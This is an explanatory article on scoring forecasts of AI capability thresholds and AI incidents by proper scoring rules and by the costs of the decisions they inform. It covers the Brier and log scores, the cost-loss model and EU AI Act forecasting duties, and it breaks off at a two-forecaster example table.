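# Scoring forecasts of AI capabilities and incidents by the cost of the decisions they inform

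## The forecasts, the decisions and the ordinary ways of scoring

Forecast evaluation compares predictions with what later happened, usually by giving each prediction a numerical score. Weather services have done it for more than a century. Researchers now apply the same scores to forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), such as when AI systems will reach a dangerous level of ability, or how many accidents and misuses will involve them next year. Companies and governments can use these forecasts to decide when to strengthen safeguards and how much to spend on them. The common scores measure how close the stated probabilities came to what happened, regardless of how anyone used the forecast. Another method scores a forecast by the cost that someone would have incurred by acting on it. The two methods can rank the same forecasters differently.

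### Three kinds of forecast

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability at which a developer or regulator expects stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. The simplest forecast about a threshold is a single probability with a deadline, say a 35% chance that some model crosses it by the end of 2028. The outcome is yes or no, which statisticians write as 1 or 0.

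A fuller forecast spreads probability over all the possible crossing dates. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to 2027, 25% to 2028, 30% to 2029 and the remaining 35% to later years or never. Adding the first two figures gives the simpler forecast of 35% by the end of 2028, and other year-end deadlines can be handled the same way. The median, the point by which a crossing is as likely as not, falls in 2029. According to a guide from the World Meteorological Organization's WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, one type of forecast can often be turned into another by applying a cut-off. The simpler forecast can't be turned back into the fuller one, because two people who agree on 35% by the end of 2028 may give very different probabilities for 2027.

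Forecasters of AI incidents predict a count, so they assign a probability to each possible number. For next year, they might give 20% to no serious incidents, 30% to one, 25% to two and 25% to three or more. What the number means depends on the definition of an incident and on the databases that record incidents.

The useful form of forecast depends on the decision. A developer whose safeguard takes eighteen months to build mostly needs the probability of a crossing within eighteen months. If the developer is still choosing between a quick safeguard and a slow one, the whole distribution of dates matters. An agency that investigates incidents has to decide how many cases to staff for, and it worries more about a bad year than about the average.

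### A forecast that European rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk" (roughly, risks specific to the most advanced models). A company can show that it meets these duties by signing a voluntary code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code came out on 10 July 2025, and its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

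Under Measure 1.1(2)(c) of that chapter, in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), signatories forecast crossing dates. Each signatory divides a systemic risk into tiers and describes the safeguards each tier would require. It then estimates when it will have a model above the highest tier its existing models have reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the signatory must justify it, including its assumptions and uncertainties. The estimate may also draw on aggregate forecasts, surveys and estimates produced with other providers. Measure 3.1 lists reviewing past incident data and forecasting general trends, such as the growth of computing power, as possible ways to gather information about a risk.

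In principle, somebody could score these estimates later. Signatories must give the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, unredacted access to their safety frameworks and every update. They must reassess a framework at least once a year after releasing a model. Each update carries a version number and a date, so a series of dated forecasts should build up over time. But the measure doesn't include a rule for comparing the forecasts with events, or mention the losses an early or a late estimate would cause. A range with no stated probability is also hard to score, since "2027 to 2029" could express 50% confidence or 95%. And the provider is forecasting its own product, so unlike a weather forecaster, it can change the outcome by changing its plans.

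The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the code consistently. On 27 March 2026 it discussed pooled industry forecasts. The choice of score matters when forecasts are pooled, because whoever combines them has to decide how much weight to give each one, and past scores are the obvious basis for deciding. A simple average avoids that decision but gives careless and careful forecasters the same weight.

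CADE, a digital-policy project, reports in *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) that the taskforce's 17 July session covered monitoring models after release, copyright, and clauses that allow a provider to proceed when a competitor deploys a potentially unsafe system. Pooled forecasts are not among the topics it lists. Under the code's text, pooling forecasts remains optional for providers.

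The AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and it sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 16 November it also gave the Act's Advisory Forum a review of technological developments that covered capabilities and incidents, the two subjects of the forecasts, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It is less clear whether the Office has the staff to judge forecasts. When the code came out, the experts who chaired its drafting complained that nobody at the Office was responsible for scanning the frontier of AI development, and they asked for a dedicated foresight unit. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, includes their statement with its online edition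 of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

### The Brier score and the log score

A loss function measures how bad an action or a forecast was, given the outcome. A forecast score is a loss function if lower scores are better, as they are for both of the standard scores.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

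Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose that in January a forecaster gives probabilities of 80%, 30% and 10% that models will cross each of three thresholds by December, and models cross only the first. The squared differences are 0.2² = 0.04, 0.3² = 0.09 and 0.1² = 0.01, and their mean is about 0.047. A forecaster who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

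The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, averaged over the forecasts:

Log score = −(1/N) × Σ ln(qᵢ)

where qᵢ is pᵢ if event i happened and 1 − pᵢ if it did not. In the same example the forecaster gave 80%, 70% and 90% to the three actual outcomes. The terms are 0.223, 0.357 and 0.105, with a mean of about 0.228. Answering 50% throughout gives 0.693.

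The Brier and log scores differ in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. Suppose a model crosses a threshold to which one forecaster had given a 1% chance and another 0.1%. Their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their log scores are 4.6 and 6.9. A forecaster who had said 0% would get an infinite log score, and their average would stay infinite however good their later forecasts were. For dangerous capabilities that most people think unlikely, the choice between these two scores can therefore determine how forecasters rank, even before costs are considered.

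Both scores can also be used when the forecast is a distribution. The log score applies directly to a distribution over counts. If two incidents occur and the forecaster gave that count a 25% probability, the score is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. For the Brier score, one can pick a deadline or a number of incidents and score the probability that the distribution implies for it.

### Calibration and honest reporting

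A forecaster is well calibrated if events to which they give 30% happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration is desirable, but it is easy to achieve without knowing much. Suppose models cross three of ten thresholds. Forecaster A gives 30% to all ten. Forecaster B gives 60% to five of them, including the three that models cross, and 0% to the other five. Both are perfectly calibrated, but B has a better Brier score, 0.12 compared with A's 0.21, because B also separated the likely crossings from the unlikely ones. Meteorologists call this ability resolution, and they call improvement over a simple reference forecast skill. If the reference is the base rate, which is what A gave for every threshold, B has removed 43% of the error.

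Checking calibration takes many forecasts, and there are few capability thresholds. The WMO guide recommends putting error bounds on scores, especially for rare events, where samples are small. With only ten thresholds, one more or one fewer crossing can make a good forecaster look mediocre.

Forecasters who know how they will be scored may adjust what they say. A proper scoring rule is a score that a forecaster optimises, in expectation, by reporting the probabilities they believe. If any other report does strictly worse, the rule is strictly proper. The Brier score passes this test. Let a forecaster believe that an event has probability q but report p. The expected score is

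q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on p, and the first has its minimum, zero, when p = q. The expected log score is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and setting its derivative with respect to p to zero also gives p = q.

Other reasonable-looking scores can reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose the score were the absolute difference between the probability and the outcome, without squaring. A forecaster who believes in a 30% chance and reports 30% expects to lose 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. Reporting 0% reduces the expected loss to 0.30. A contest that used this score would therefore reward people for reporting no chance of a dangerous capability when they believed the chance was 30%.

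### What makes a forecast good

Propriety concerns how a forecast relates to the forecaster's beliefs, and the scores themselves concern how it relates to events. In a 1993 essay, the meteorologist Allan Murphy distinguished these two relations and added a third, between the forecast and its user. In his terms, consistency is how well a forecast matches the forecaster's own judgement, quality is how well forecasts match the observations, and value is the benefit, economic or other, that decision makers gain by using the forecasts.

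Consistency is hard to check from outside. Brooks and Doswell (1996), comparing ways to verify weather forecasts, wrote that they could say nothing about it because a record of forecasts and observations does not show what the forecaster thought. A proper score gets round this difficulty by giving forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. An outsider can, however, see when a forecast leaves out uncertainty. Murphy called this habit "an extreme form of inconsistency", in a passage quoted in Brown's *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, and held that it generally does the most damage to quality and value as well. An AI forecaster does this by naming only 2029 as the crossing date while privately thinking anything from 2027 to 2035 quite possible.

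The WMO guide lists nine attributes of forecast quality from Murphy's work, including bias, accuracy, skill and resolution, and a single score can easily make forecasts look better than they are. In the guide's invented year of yes-or-no rain forecasts, 83% were correct. But rain fell on only 105 of the 365 days, so a forecaster who said "no" every day would have been right 71% of the time. If rain had fallen on only five days, that forecaster would have been right 99% of the time.

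A forecast's value to its users may not match its quality on any of these measures. The guide gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is excellent by any measure of quality but helps nobody. In the opposite example, a computer model predicts isolated thunderstorms in a region, and storms do occur there, but not in the spots it predicted. The model would score poorly on most standard measures, though its output could be very useful to someone drafting a public forecast. Murphy concluded that the relation between quality and value is nonlinear. If quality is reduced to a single dimension, the relation may not even be monotonic, so a forecast with a better score can be worth less to its user.

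Fog at airports is a harder case. Missing it is so costly that the WMO guide accepts that deliberately overforecasting it may be justified despite the false alarms. The guide warns that such forecasts will do very badly on scores built on squared errors, and suggests that the hit rate, the share of actual fogs that the forecaster predicted, may serve better. The concern about costs is sound, but a forecaster can get a perfect hit rate by predicting fog every day. Deliberate overforecasting also gives up consistency for no clear gain. If an airport's cost ratio (the cost of protecting divided by the loss that protection would avert) is 10%, it will prepare when a forecaster reports an honest 20%. The user's decision then accounts for the asymmetry in costs, and an airline with different costs can use the same forecast.

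This airport acts the same way at any probability above 10%. The Brier score still distinguishes a forecaster who said 20% from one who said 60%, and over a season that difference may decide which of them ranks higher, even though both forecasts cost the airport the same amount. Whether rankings should follow quality or value depends on how much weight to give such cases. Ranking by quality is convenient because one ranking serves everybody and requires only the forecasts and the outcomes. A forecast's value depends on who uses it, so a single forecast has a separate value for each user. If a company's estimate of when it will reach its next risk tier is too early, it pays for safeguards that go unused. If the estimate is too late, much of the harm may fall on other people. To rank such estimates by value, one must first specify whose decision they served and how much loss each mistake in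 that decision would have caused.

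## Deriving a score from a decision

Suppose a developer has to decide in January whether to build a safeguard that will be needed if some model crosses a capability threshold by December. There are two possible actions and two possible outcomes, so four costs fully describe the problem. Given those costs, we can work out which action a forecast of the crossing would have led the developer to take, and what that action would have cost.

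### The three steps

The first step is to specify the loss from each action under each outcome. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009), Tilmann Gneiting allows this loss to be a "monetary or societal cost", so it can include harm to people other than the developer. The second step is to find the Bayes act, the action with the lowest expected loss according to the forecast. Once the outcome is known, the forecast's score is the loss from the Bayes act under that outcome.

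Suppose the safeguard costs 2 and an unprotected crossing costs 40, both in millions of dollars. If a forecaster gives the crossing a 7% chance, waiting has an expected cost of 0.07 × 40 = 2.8, more than the 2 it costs to build. The Bayes act is to build, and the forecast scores 2 whether or not a model crosses. With a 3% forecast, waiting has an expected cost of 1.2, so the Bayes act is to wait. That forecast scores 0 if no model crosses and 40 if one does.

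Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, give the general form. Write ℓ(a, y) for the loss of action a under outcome y, and a_Q for the Bayes act under forecast Q. The score is

S(Q, y) = ℓ(a_Q, y).

The developer in this calculation is hypothetical. A real developer might have ignored the forecast or started building too late, and so incurred very different costs. This is acceptable if the aim is to judge the forecast, but a decision-based score is therefore not a record of money actually lost.

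### Proper, but often not strictly proper

Forecasters scored in this way can't improve their expected score by misreporting. Suppose a forecaster believes distribution P and reports Q. The user then takes action a_Q, which the forecaster expects to cost E_P[ℓ(a_Q, y)], where E_P is the average over outcomes according to P. But a_P is by definition the action that makes this average as small as possible. Therefore

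E_P[S(Q, y)] = E_P[ℓ(a_Q, y)] ≥ E_P[ℓ(a_P, y)] = E_P[S(P, y)],

and the score is proper. The argument needs a best action to exist, but otherwise the loss can be almost anything. It can be lopsided, or jump suddenly at some level of harm. If two actions tie, as building and waiting do at a forecast of exactly 5%, the scorer picks one by convention. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) notes that the choice may change particular scores but leaves the fundamental properties of the rule alone.

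*Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (2023) calls scores derived from decisions "Bayes scoring rules". It starts with a decision that matters in the field, here the allocation of resources in an epidemic, and derives a proper score from it. In much of the statistical literature, researchers instead start with a summary such as the median and ask whether any score would reward people for reporting it correctly.

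The same construction can repair an improper score, as *Properization* (2018) points out. Under the absolute-difference score, a forecaster who believes 30% does better by reporting 0%. The scorer can make that adjustment instead, replacing every probability below 50% with 0% and every probability above 50% with 100% before taking the absolute difference. The forecaster then no longer gains by reporting 0%, because reports of 0% and 30% receive the same score.

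This score can't distinguish a forecast of 30% from one of 0%, so it is proper but not strictly proper. Under any decision-based score, two forecasts that lead to the same action score the same. In the safeguard example, a forecaster who believes 7% gets the best expected score by reporting 7%, but would do equally well by reporting 70%, since both are above the threshold. This is a serious weakness if the forecasts will also serve other users, whose thresholds may lie between 7% and 70%.

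Some decisions do lead to strictly proper scores. Suppose the developer can choose any strength of safeguard x between 0 and 1, and the loss is x² if no model crosses and (1 − x)² if one does. With a crossing probability of p, the expected loss is

(1 − p)x² + p(1 − x)²,

and the best choice is x = p. Every change in the forecast now changes the action, and the resulting score is the Brier score.

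Every proper score comes from some decision problem. *Proper Calibeating* states this equivalence and traces it to work by Savage in 1971. *Persuasive Privacy* (2026) gives a proof, which it calls "somewhat trivial", in which the action is the forecast itself and the loss is the score. Since the score is proper, the best action is to report one's belief, so the construction returns the original score. The Brier and log scores are therefore decision-based too, but the proof only supplies a decision about what to report. It gives no reason to think that either score matches the losses a developer or regulator faces.

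### Protecting or waiting

Meteorologists have studied the two-action problem since the early twentieth century, under the name of the cost-loss model. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces it to a 1922 paper by Ångström. A user can pay C to protect against an event, or wait and lose L if the event happens. The expenses are:

| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
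| Protect | C | C |
| Wait | L | 0 |

If the event has probability p, protecting costs C and waiting costs pL on average. Protecting is worthwhile when pL is at least C, or

p ≥ C/L.

The right-hand side is the cost ratio, c. In the example it is 2/40, or 5%. The absolute amounts don't affect the decision, so a user with C = 200 and L = 4,000 would act on the same forecasts.

Protection against an AI threat may not work every time. If it works with probability e, a user who protects still expects to lose (1 − e)pL on top of the cost C. Protecting is then worthwhile when C + (1 − e)pL ≤ pL, which simplifies to

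p ≥ C/(eL).

A safeguard that works half the time doubles the threshold in the example to 10%. At a forecast of 7%, the developer should now wait, because building has an expected cost of 2 + 0.5 × 2.8 = 3.4, compared with 2.8 for waiting. If the safeguard works less than 5% of the time, the threshold is above 100%, and no forecast can justify building it. Some losses from an event happen whatever the user does, so Laugesen, Thyer and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible forecast value metric suitable for a wide range of decisions*, divide the cost of acting by only the avoidable part of the loss. This is the same correction, with eL as the avoidable part. If a safeguard would prevent a tenth of the harm from a dangerous capability, dividing by the total harm makes the cost ratio ten times too low.

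Richardson collects cost ratios from studies of real decisions, including 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel on aircraft and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. All are small, and he argues on general economic grounds that low ratios are more common than high ones. The sample is tiny and consists of routine weather decisions, for which users have long records of costs. Still, it suggests that a threshold of 5% is not unusual and that many ordinary businesses should act on events they think quite unlikely.

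### Expense and regret

The scores so far are expenses, meaning everything the user pays or loses. A scorer can also use regret, which is the expense minus the lowest expense possible under the outcome that occurred. With C = 2 and L = 40:

| Action and outcome | Expense | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Build, and a model crosses | 2 | 0 |
| Build, and no model crosses | 2 | 2 |
| Wait, and a model crosses | 40 | 38 |
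| Wait, and no model crosses | 0 | 0 |

Building before a crossing has zero regret, because even someone who knew the future would have paid the 2. Regret also makes the trade-off between errors easier to see. A miss has a regret of 38 and a false alarm has a regret of 2, so the developer should accept up to 19 false alarms to avoid one miss. Dividing these regrets by 40 gives 1 − c and c. The 5% threshold is the false-alarm regret divided by the sum of the two regrets.

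Expense and regret rank forecasters the same way. Regret is expense minus 2 when a model crosses, and equals expense when none does. This adjustment depends only on the outcome, so it's the same for every forecaster who answered the question and doesn't change the differences between their scores. Lieli and Stinchcombe (2012), in *On the Recoverability of Forecasters' Preferences*, prove the corresponding result for forecasters who choose what to report. Multiplying a loss function by a positive constant, or adding a term that depends only on the outcome, doesn't change their best forecasts.

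The equivalence between expense and regret fails if forecasters answered different questions. Suppose two forecasters each make ten perfect forecasts, and models cross four of the first one's thresholds but only one of the second's. Their average expenses are 0.8 and 0.2, but both have an average regret of zero. Regret is therefore safer when records only partly overlap, although it doesn't adjust for one set of questions being harder than another.

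### Single-number forecasts

Many people state a forecast as one number, such as the year they expect a crossing. The best number depends on the costs of being wrong in each direction. Suppose a developer prepares its safeguards for a forecast date f. If the crossing comes later than f, each month of idle safeguards costs 1. If it comes earlier, each month without safeguards costs 9. This loss is asymmetric because errors in one direction cost more than equal errors in the other.

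Now consider moving f one month later. If no crossing has occurred by f, the move saves 1. If one has, the move costs another 9. Writing F(f) for the probability of a crossing by date f, the move is worthwhile as long as 1 − F(f) is greater than 9F(f). The best date is where the two are equal, at F(f) = 1/10. In general, if each month too early costs k₁ and each month too late costs k₂, differentiating the expected loss gives

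F(f) = k₁/(k₁ + k₂).

The best report is therefore a quantile, the date by which the crossing has a given probability of having happened. With equal costs, it is the median. With costs of 1 and 9, the forecaster described earlier, who gave 2027 a 10% probability and whose median fell in 2029, should report the end of 2027. Statisticians call a score with these two rates a quantile loss. They call a summary elicitable if some score makes its true value the best report, so the calculation shows that quantiles are elicitable.

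The costs do not have to be linear in months. Lieli and Stinchcombe show that the best report is still the same quantile on a stretched time scale, such as a logarithmic one, provided that both kinds of error are measured on that scale.

A forecaster who follows this rule will look biased, because the crossing will come after the date they named for nine thresholds out of ten. Someone who averages the errors may conclude that the forecaster is an alarmist, even though each date is the most useful one for a developer with those costs. *Testable Implications of Forecast Optimality* (Patton and Timmermann, 2005) makes the same point about economic forecasts. Almost all tests of forecasters' rationality had assumed squared-error loss, for which the best forecast is the mean and errors should average zero. Under other loss functions, a biased forecast can be optimal, so earlier findings of irrationality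 may have been premature.

This defence has limits, because the costs determine how often an optimal forecast should err in each direction. With costs of 1 and 9, about a tenth of crossings should come before the forecast date. If only one in a hundred does, the forecaster is too early even given the developer's costs. Patton and Timmermann generalize the check by replacing the error with the change in loss from a small change in the forecast, which averages zero when the forecast is optimal. The costs have to be known before the results, because a forecaster who can choose them afterwards can excuse almost any bias.

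### From a correction for bias to a theory of decisions

In *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function* (1969), the economist Clive Granger argued that the costs of forecast errors in economics and management are unlikely to be quadratic and are often asymmetric. He suggested making the usual forecast and adding a constant to it. The constant can be zero for a suitable symmetric cost function, and it is easy to calculate for an asymmetric linear one.

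He recognized that a constant correction was useful but suboptimal. The best correction usually depends on how uncertain the forecast is. If a forecaster's uncertainty about a crossing date follows a normal distribution, then with the linear costs of 1 and 9, the best date is 1.28 standard deviations before the mean. That is about 8 months if the standard deviation is 6 months and about 15 months if it is 12. A central theme of *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, by the economists Christoffersen and Diebold, is that the best amount of bias generally changes over time along with the uncertainty.

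The correction grows even faster with uncertainty when each extra month of lateness does more harm than the last. Granger (1999), in *Outline of forecast theory using generalized cost functions*, discusses a cost that rises exponentially for errors in one direction and roughly linearly in the other. If the outcome is normally distributed, the best forecast under this cost differs from the mean by an amount proportional to the variance, so doubling the standard deviation from 6 to 12 months raises a 4-month correction to 16 months.

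Granger's 1999 paper gives everyday examples of asymmetry. Arriving ten minutes early for a plane is better than arriving ten minutes late, and a lecture room with 20 spare seats is better than one that is 20 seats short. If the loss per unit is a + b when a forecast is too low and a when it is too high, the best report is the quantile at level (a + b)/(2a + b). The paper describes this as the median when a = b, but that is a mistake. The formula gives two-thirds when a = b, and the median when b = 0. Granger concludes more broadly that forecasters should generally supply the whole predicted distribution, so that each user can find the number that suits their own losses. Users can't do this with a single date chosen for somebody else.

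These papers mostly treat cost as a function of the size and direction of the error, with little attention to the decision behind it. In a working paper, Granger and the economist Hashem Pesaran (1996) proposed evaluating forecasts by their average realized value to the decision maker. Their 2000 article, *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy*, sets out the problem with two states and two actions, and then a more general one. They observed that meteorologists had continued to use decision theory in this way, while standard textbooks on economic forecasting hardly mentioned it. With this approach, costs come from things a user can describe, such as the price of a safeguard and the harm it would prevent, so nobody has to guess how bad an error of 0.2 is.

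Granger and Machina (2006), in *Forecasting and Decision Theory*, asked what form a loss function must take if it is derived from a decision. They start with a utility function, which measures how much the user values each combination of action and outcome. Given a single-number forecast, the user takes the action that would be best if that number were exactly right. The loss is the utility the user gives up by acting on the forecast instead of the true outcome.

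When a score is derived from a decision, a forecast of exactly what happens must score at least as well as any other forecast, because it leads to the best action. Lieli and Stinchcombe note that this condition holds automatically in Granger and Machina's framework. Suppose a regulator wants six months' warning of a dangerous capability and therefore gives the best score to forecasts that name a date six months before the crossing. The condition rules out this score. A regulator who knew the true date would start preparing six months ahead of it, so the lead time should be part of the action, and the forecast should name the true date.

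Squared error meets that condition but imposes much more, and Granger and Machina find the implied preferences highly restrictive and not particularly realistic. The algebra is short. Let U(y, a) be the utility of action a under outcome y, let h(y) be the utility of the best action for that outcome, and let g(a) be the outcome for which a would be the best action. If the loss is k times the squared error, with k a positive constant, then

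U(y, a) = h(y) − k(y − g(a))².

For a developer preparing for a crossing, this means that being six months late costs the same as being six months early, and that a twelve-month error costs four times as much as a six-month one. It also means that a six-month error costs the same in 2027 as in 2035, when safeguards may be cheaper or models more widespread.

Granger and Machina reject the argument that squared error is justified because any smooth loss looks quadratic when errors are small. Even where the approximation holds, the curve can be steeper around some outcomes than others, while squared error uses the same coefficient k everywhere. They propose "location-dependent" loss functions, in which the loss from an error can depend on where it occurs as well as on its size.

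Their theory also covers cases in which a single number leads the user to the same decision as the full distribution would. According to Patton and Timmermann, an earlier version of the work shows that such a number exists under conditions on the curvature of the utility function. For the developer with linear costs of 1 and 9, the number is the 10% quantile.

### Relative economic value

An average expense of 1.0 per decision is hard to interpret without knowing what the user would have spent anyway. Relative economic value compares it with two reference points. Let E_base be the average expense of someone who knows only the base rate, E_forecast the average expense of someone who uses the forecast, and E_perfect the average expense with perfect foresight. Then

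V = (E_base − E_forecast)/(E_base − E_perfect).

A value of 1 means the forecast saves as much as perfect foresight would. A value of 0 means it saves nothing, and a negative value means the user would have done better to ignore it.

In the cost-loss model, someone who knows that the event occurs in a share o of cases will either always protect, at a cost of C, or never protect, at an average cost of oL. They pick the cheaper, so E_base = min(C, oL). With perfect foresight they protect only when the event is coming, so E_perfect = oC. For the forecast, let h be the share of all cases that are hits, f the share that are false alarms and m the share that are misses. The user pays C for each hit or false alarm and loses L for each miss. Dividing everything by L gives

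V = [min(o, c) − (h + f)c − m]/[min(o, c) − oc].

The cost ratio c appears throughout, so the same forecasts have different values for different users. Suppose a forecaster issues yes-or-no warnings about 100 thresholds, of which models cross ten. The forecaster warns 30 times and catches nine of the ten crossings. If protection always costs 2, the value of these warnings depends on the loss averted as follows:

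| Loss averted (L) | Cost ratio (c) | Expense using base rate | Expense using warnings | Expense with perfect foresight | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1% | 2.00 | 2.60 | 0.20 | −0.33 |
| 40 | 5% | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 10% | 2.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.20 | −1.20 |

When L is 200, one missed crossing costs so much that the user should always protect. When L is 4, the 21 false alarms cost more than the nine hits save. The value is highest when the cost ratio equals the base rate, here 10%. At that ratio, always protecting and never protecting are equally good, so the user has the most to gain from information. Richardson shows that the peak value equals the share of events that the forecaster caught minus the share of non-events that got a warning, here 9/10 − 21/90, or 0.67. Meteorologists call this difference the Kuipers score, and Granger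 and Pesaran connected it with tests of market timing in finance.

Real weather forecasts show the same pattern. Richardson evaluated single-run forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts that predicted, five days ahead, whether more than 1 mm of rain would fall in a day. In the northern hemisphere outside the tropics in winter 2001–02, users with a cost ratio near 0.3 could get up to 40% of the value of perfect forecasts, while those with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 got no benefit. The centre's probability forecasts were worth more to every user and helped over a wider range of ratios, because each user could choose the probability at which to act.

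That advantage partly depends on how the evaluator sets the users' thresholds. Many studies calculate the value at every possible threshold and keep the highest, which assumes that users knew the best one in advance. Laugesen and colleagues warn that this overestimates the value of a forecast. The three-step construction is stricter, since it has the user act whenever the stated probability reaches the cost ratio c. If a forecaster says 4% for events that happen 8% of the time, a developer with a cost ratio of 5% will wait when it should build, which worsens the forecast's score. Richardson advises correcting such biases before users see the probabilities. A scorer who does this is evaluating the corrected forecast, which may be what a regulator wants to know about, but the result shouldn't be credited to the original forecaster.

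For a given user and set of questions, V ranks forecasters in the same order as expense or regret, because E_base and E_perfect don't depend on the forecaster. V also adds a scale, which can be misleading for AI forecasts. The base rate in the formula comes from the outcomes themselves, so the reference user has information that nobody had when making the forecasts. A weather service can estimate the base rate well from decades of records, but there is no comparable record for dangerous capabilities. And if no model crosses any threshold during the scoring period, E_base and E_perfect are both zero, so V is undefined. Average expense and regret still work, but they then measure only the cost of false alarms.

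The formula also assumes a user who has only two options and cares only about the average expense. Laugesen and colleagues used expected utility theory to develop a measure that allows for several levels of response and for users who dislike risk, and they tried it on forecasts of river flow in Australia's Murray–Darling basin. For users with high cost ratios, treating a graded decision as yes-or-no gave a misleading value for forecasts more than a week ahead. A developer that can build a quick safeguard, build a slow one or delay a release also has a graded decision. The three steps still apply, with one row of losses for each option.

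## When a change of costs changes the ranking

A developer with a cost ratio of 5% and another with a ratio of 30% can compare the same two forecasters and have good reason to prefer different ones. The Brier score gives everyone the same ranking. It combines the losses of users with low and high cost ratios, using weights that we can calculate exactly for yes-or-no events.

### The cost ratios behind a score

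Consider a user who protects when the forecast p is above their cost ratio c. Measured as regret and as a share of the loss L, a false alarm costs this user c and a miss costs 1 − c. Now keep a single forecast fixed and imagine a population of users with cost ratios spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the event does not happen, every user with a ratio below p has protected for nothing. If it does happen, every user with a ratio of p or more has waited and suffers a miss. The average regret over the whole population is

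∫₀ᵖ c dc = p²/2 if the event does not happen, and

∫ₚ¹ (1 − c) dc = (1 − p)²/2 if it does.

The Brier score of the same forecast is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't, which is twice the average regret. For example, if an event forecast at 30% happens, the average regret is 0.245 and the Brier score is 0.49.

The factor of two does not affect rankings, but it is easy to omit. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) assigns a cost of c to a false alarm and 1 − c to a miss, then omits the factor when it equates the Brier score with average regret. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem by setting the costs at 2c and 2(1 − c).

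The log score comes from the same regrets with uneven weights. If a user with cost ratio c gets weight 1/(c(1 − c)), the totals are

∫₀ᵖ 1/(1 − c) dc = −ln(1 − p) if the event does not happen, and

∫ₚ¹ 1/c dc = −ln p if it does,

which is the log score with no extra factor. These weights grow rapidly near 0 and 1. The Brier score gives more than four times as much weight to cost ratios between 10% and 50% as to those between 1% and 10%. The log score gives slightly more weight to the lower range. Flores and colleagues describe it as an even average over the log-odds of the cost ratio, ln(c/(1 − c)), and point out that this emphasizes rare events with severe consequences.

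This also explains why a forecaster who says 0% gets an infinite log score if the event happens. Each user loses at most L from a miss, but the total is infinite because the weights increase without limit as the cost ratio approaches zero. Dimitriadis and colleagues found a case among forecasts of solar flares for 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193, but its log score was infinite and Trinity's was 0.587. They quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who objected that the log score treats giving zero probability to something extremely improbable as "an unforgivable sin". His objection is weaker for dangerous capabilities than for solar flares, because some users may have cost ratios well below 1% and a forecast of zero would leave all of them unprotected. But it is hard to see why their losses should outweigh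 any finite loss to everybody else.

Every other proper score for yes-or-no events has weights of this kind too. Let S₀(p) be the score if the event does not happen and S₁(p) the score if it does. A forecaster who believes q and reports p expects (1 − q)S₀(p) + qS₁(p). Under a proper score this is lowest at p = q, so for a smooth score

(1 − p)S₀′(p) + pS₁′(p) = 0.

Call S₀′(p)/p the weight, w(p). The equation then gives S₁′(p) = −(1 − p)w(p). Integrating both derivatives, and leaving out constants that don't depend on the forecast, we get

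S₀(p) = ∫₀ᵖ c w(c) dc and S₁(p) = ∫ₚ¹ (1 − c) w(c) dc.

These are the same regrets as before, weighted by w. The slope of the expected score is w(p)(p − q), so a negative weight would reward forecasters for moving away from their beliefs. For the Brier score, S₀′ is 2p, so w = 2 for every p. For the log score, S₀′ is 1/(1 − p), so w = 1/(p(1 − p)).

*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) traces the result to Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966 and to Schervish in 1989. The result also covers scores that jump as the forecast probability changes, which can put all their weight on a single cost ratio. The loss from one protect-or-wait decision is a score of this type. Accuracy, the share of cases in which a forecaster put the probability on the correct side of 50%, is another. It puts all its weight at c = 50%, where a false alarm and a miss are equally bad. Flores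 and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024, and accuracy was the most common measure for yes-or-no classifiers at two of them. Few researchers who judge a medical test or a sentencing tool by its accuracy would defend treating the two errors as equally bad.

### Two calibrated forecasters who change places

Suppose two forecasters each give probabilities for the same 100 capability thresholds, and models cross ten of them.

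| Forecaster | Forecast | Thresholds | Crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 50 | 0 |
| A | 20% | 50 | 10 |
| B | 4.44% | 90 | 4 |
| B | 60% | 10 | 6 |

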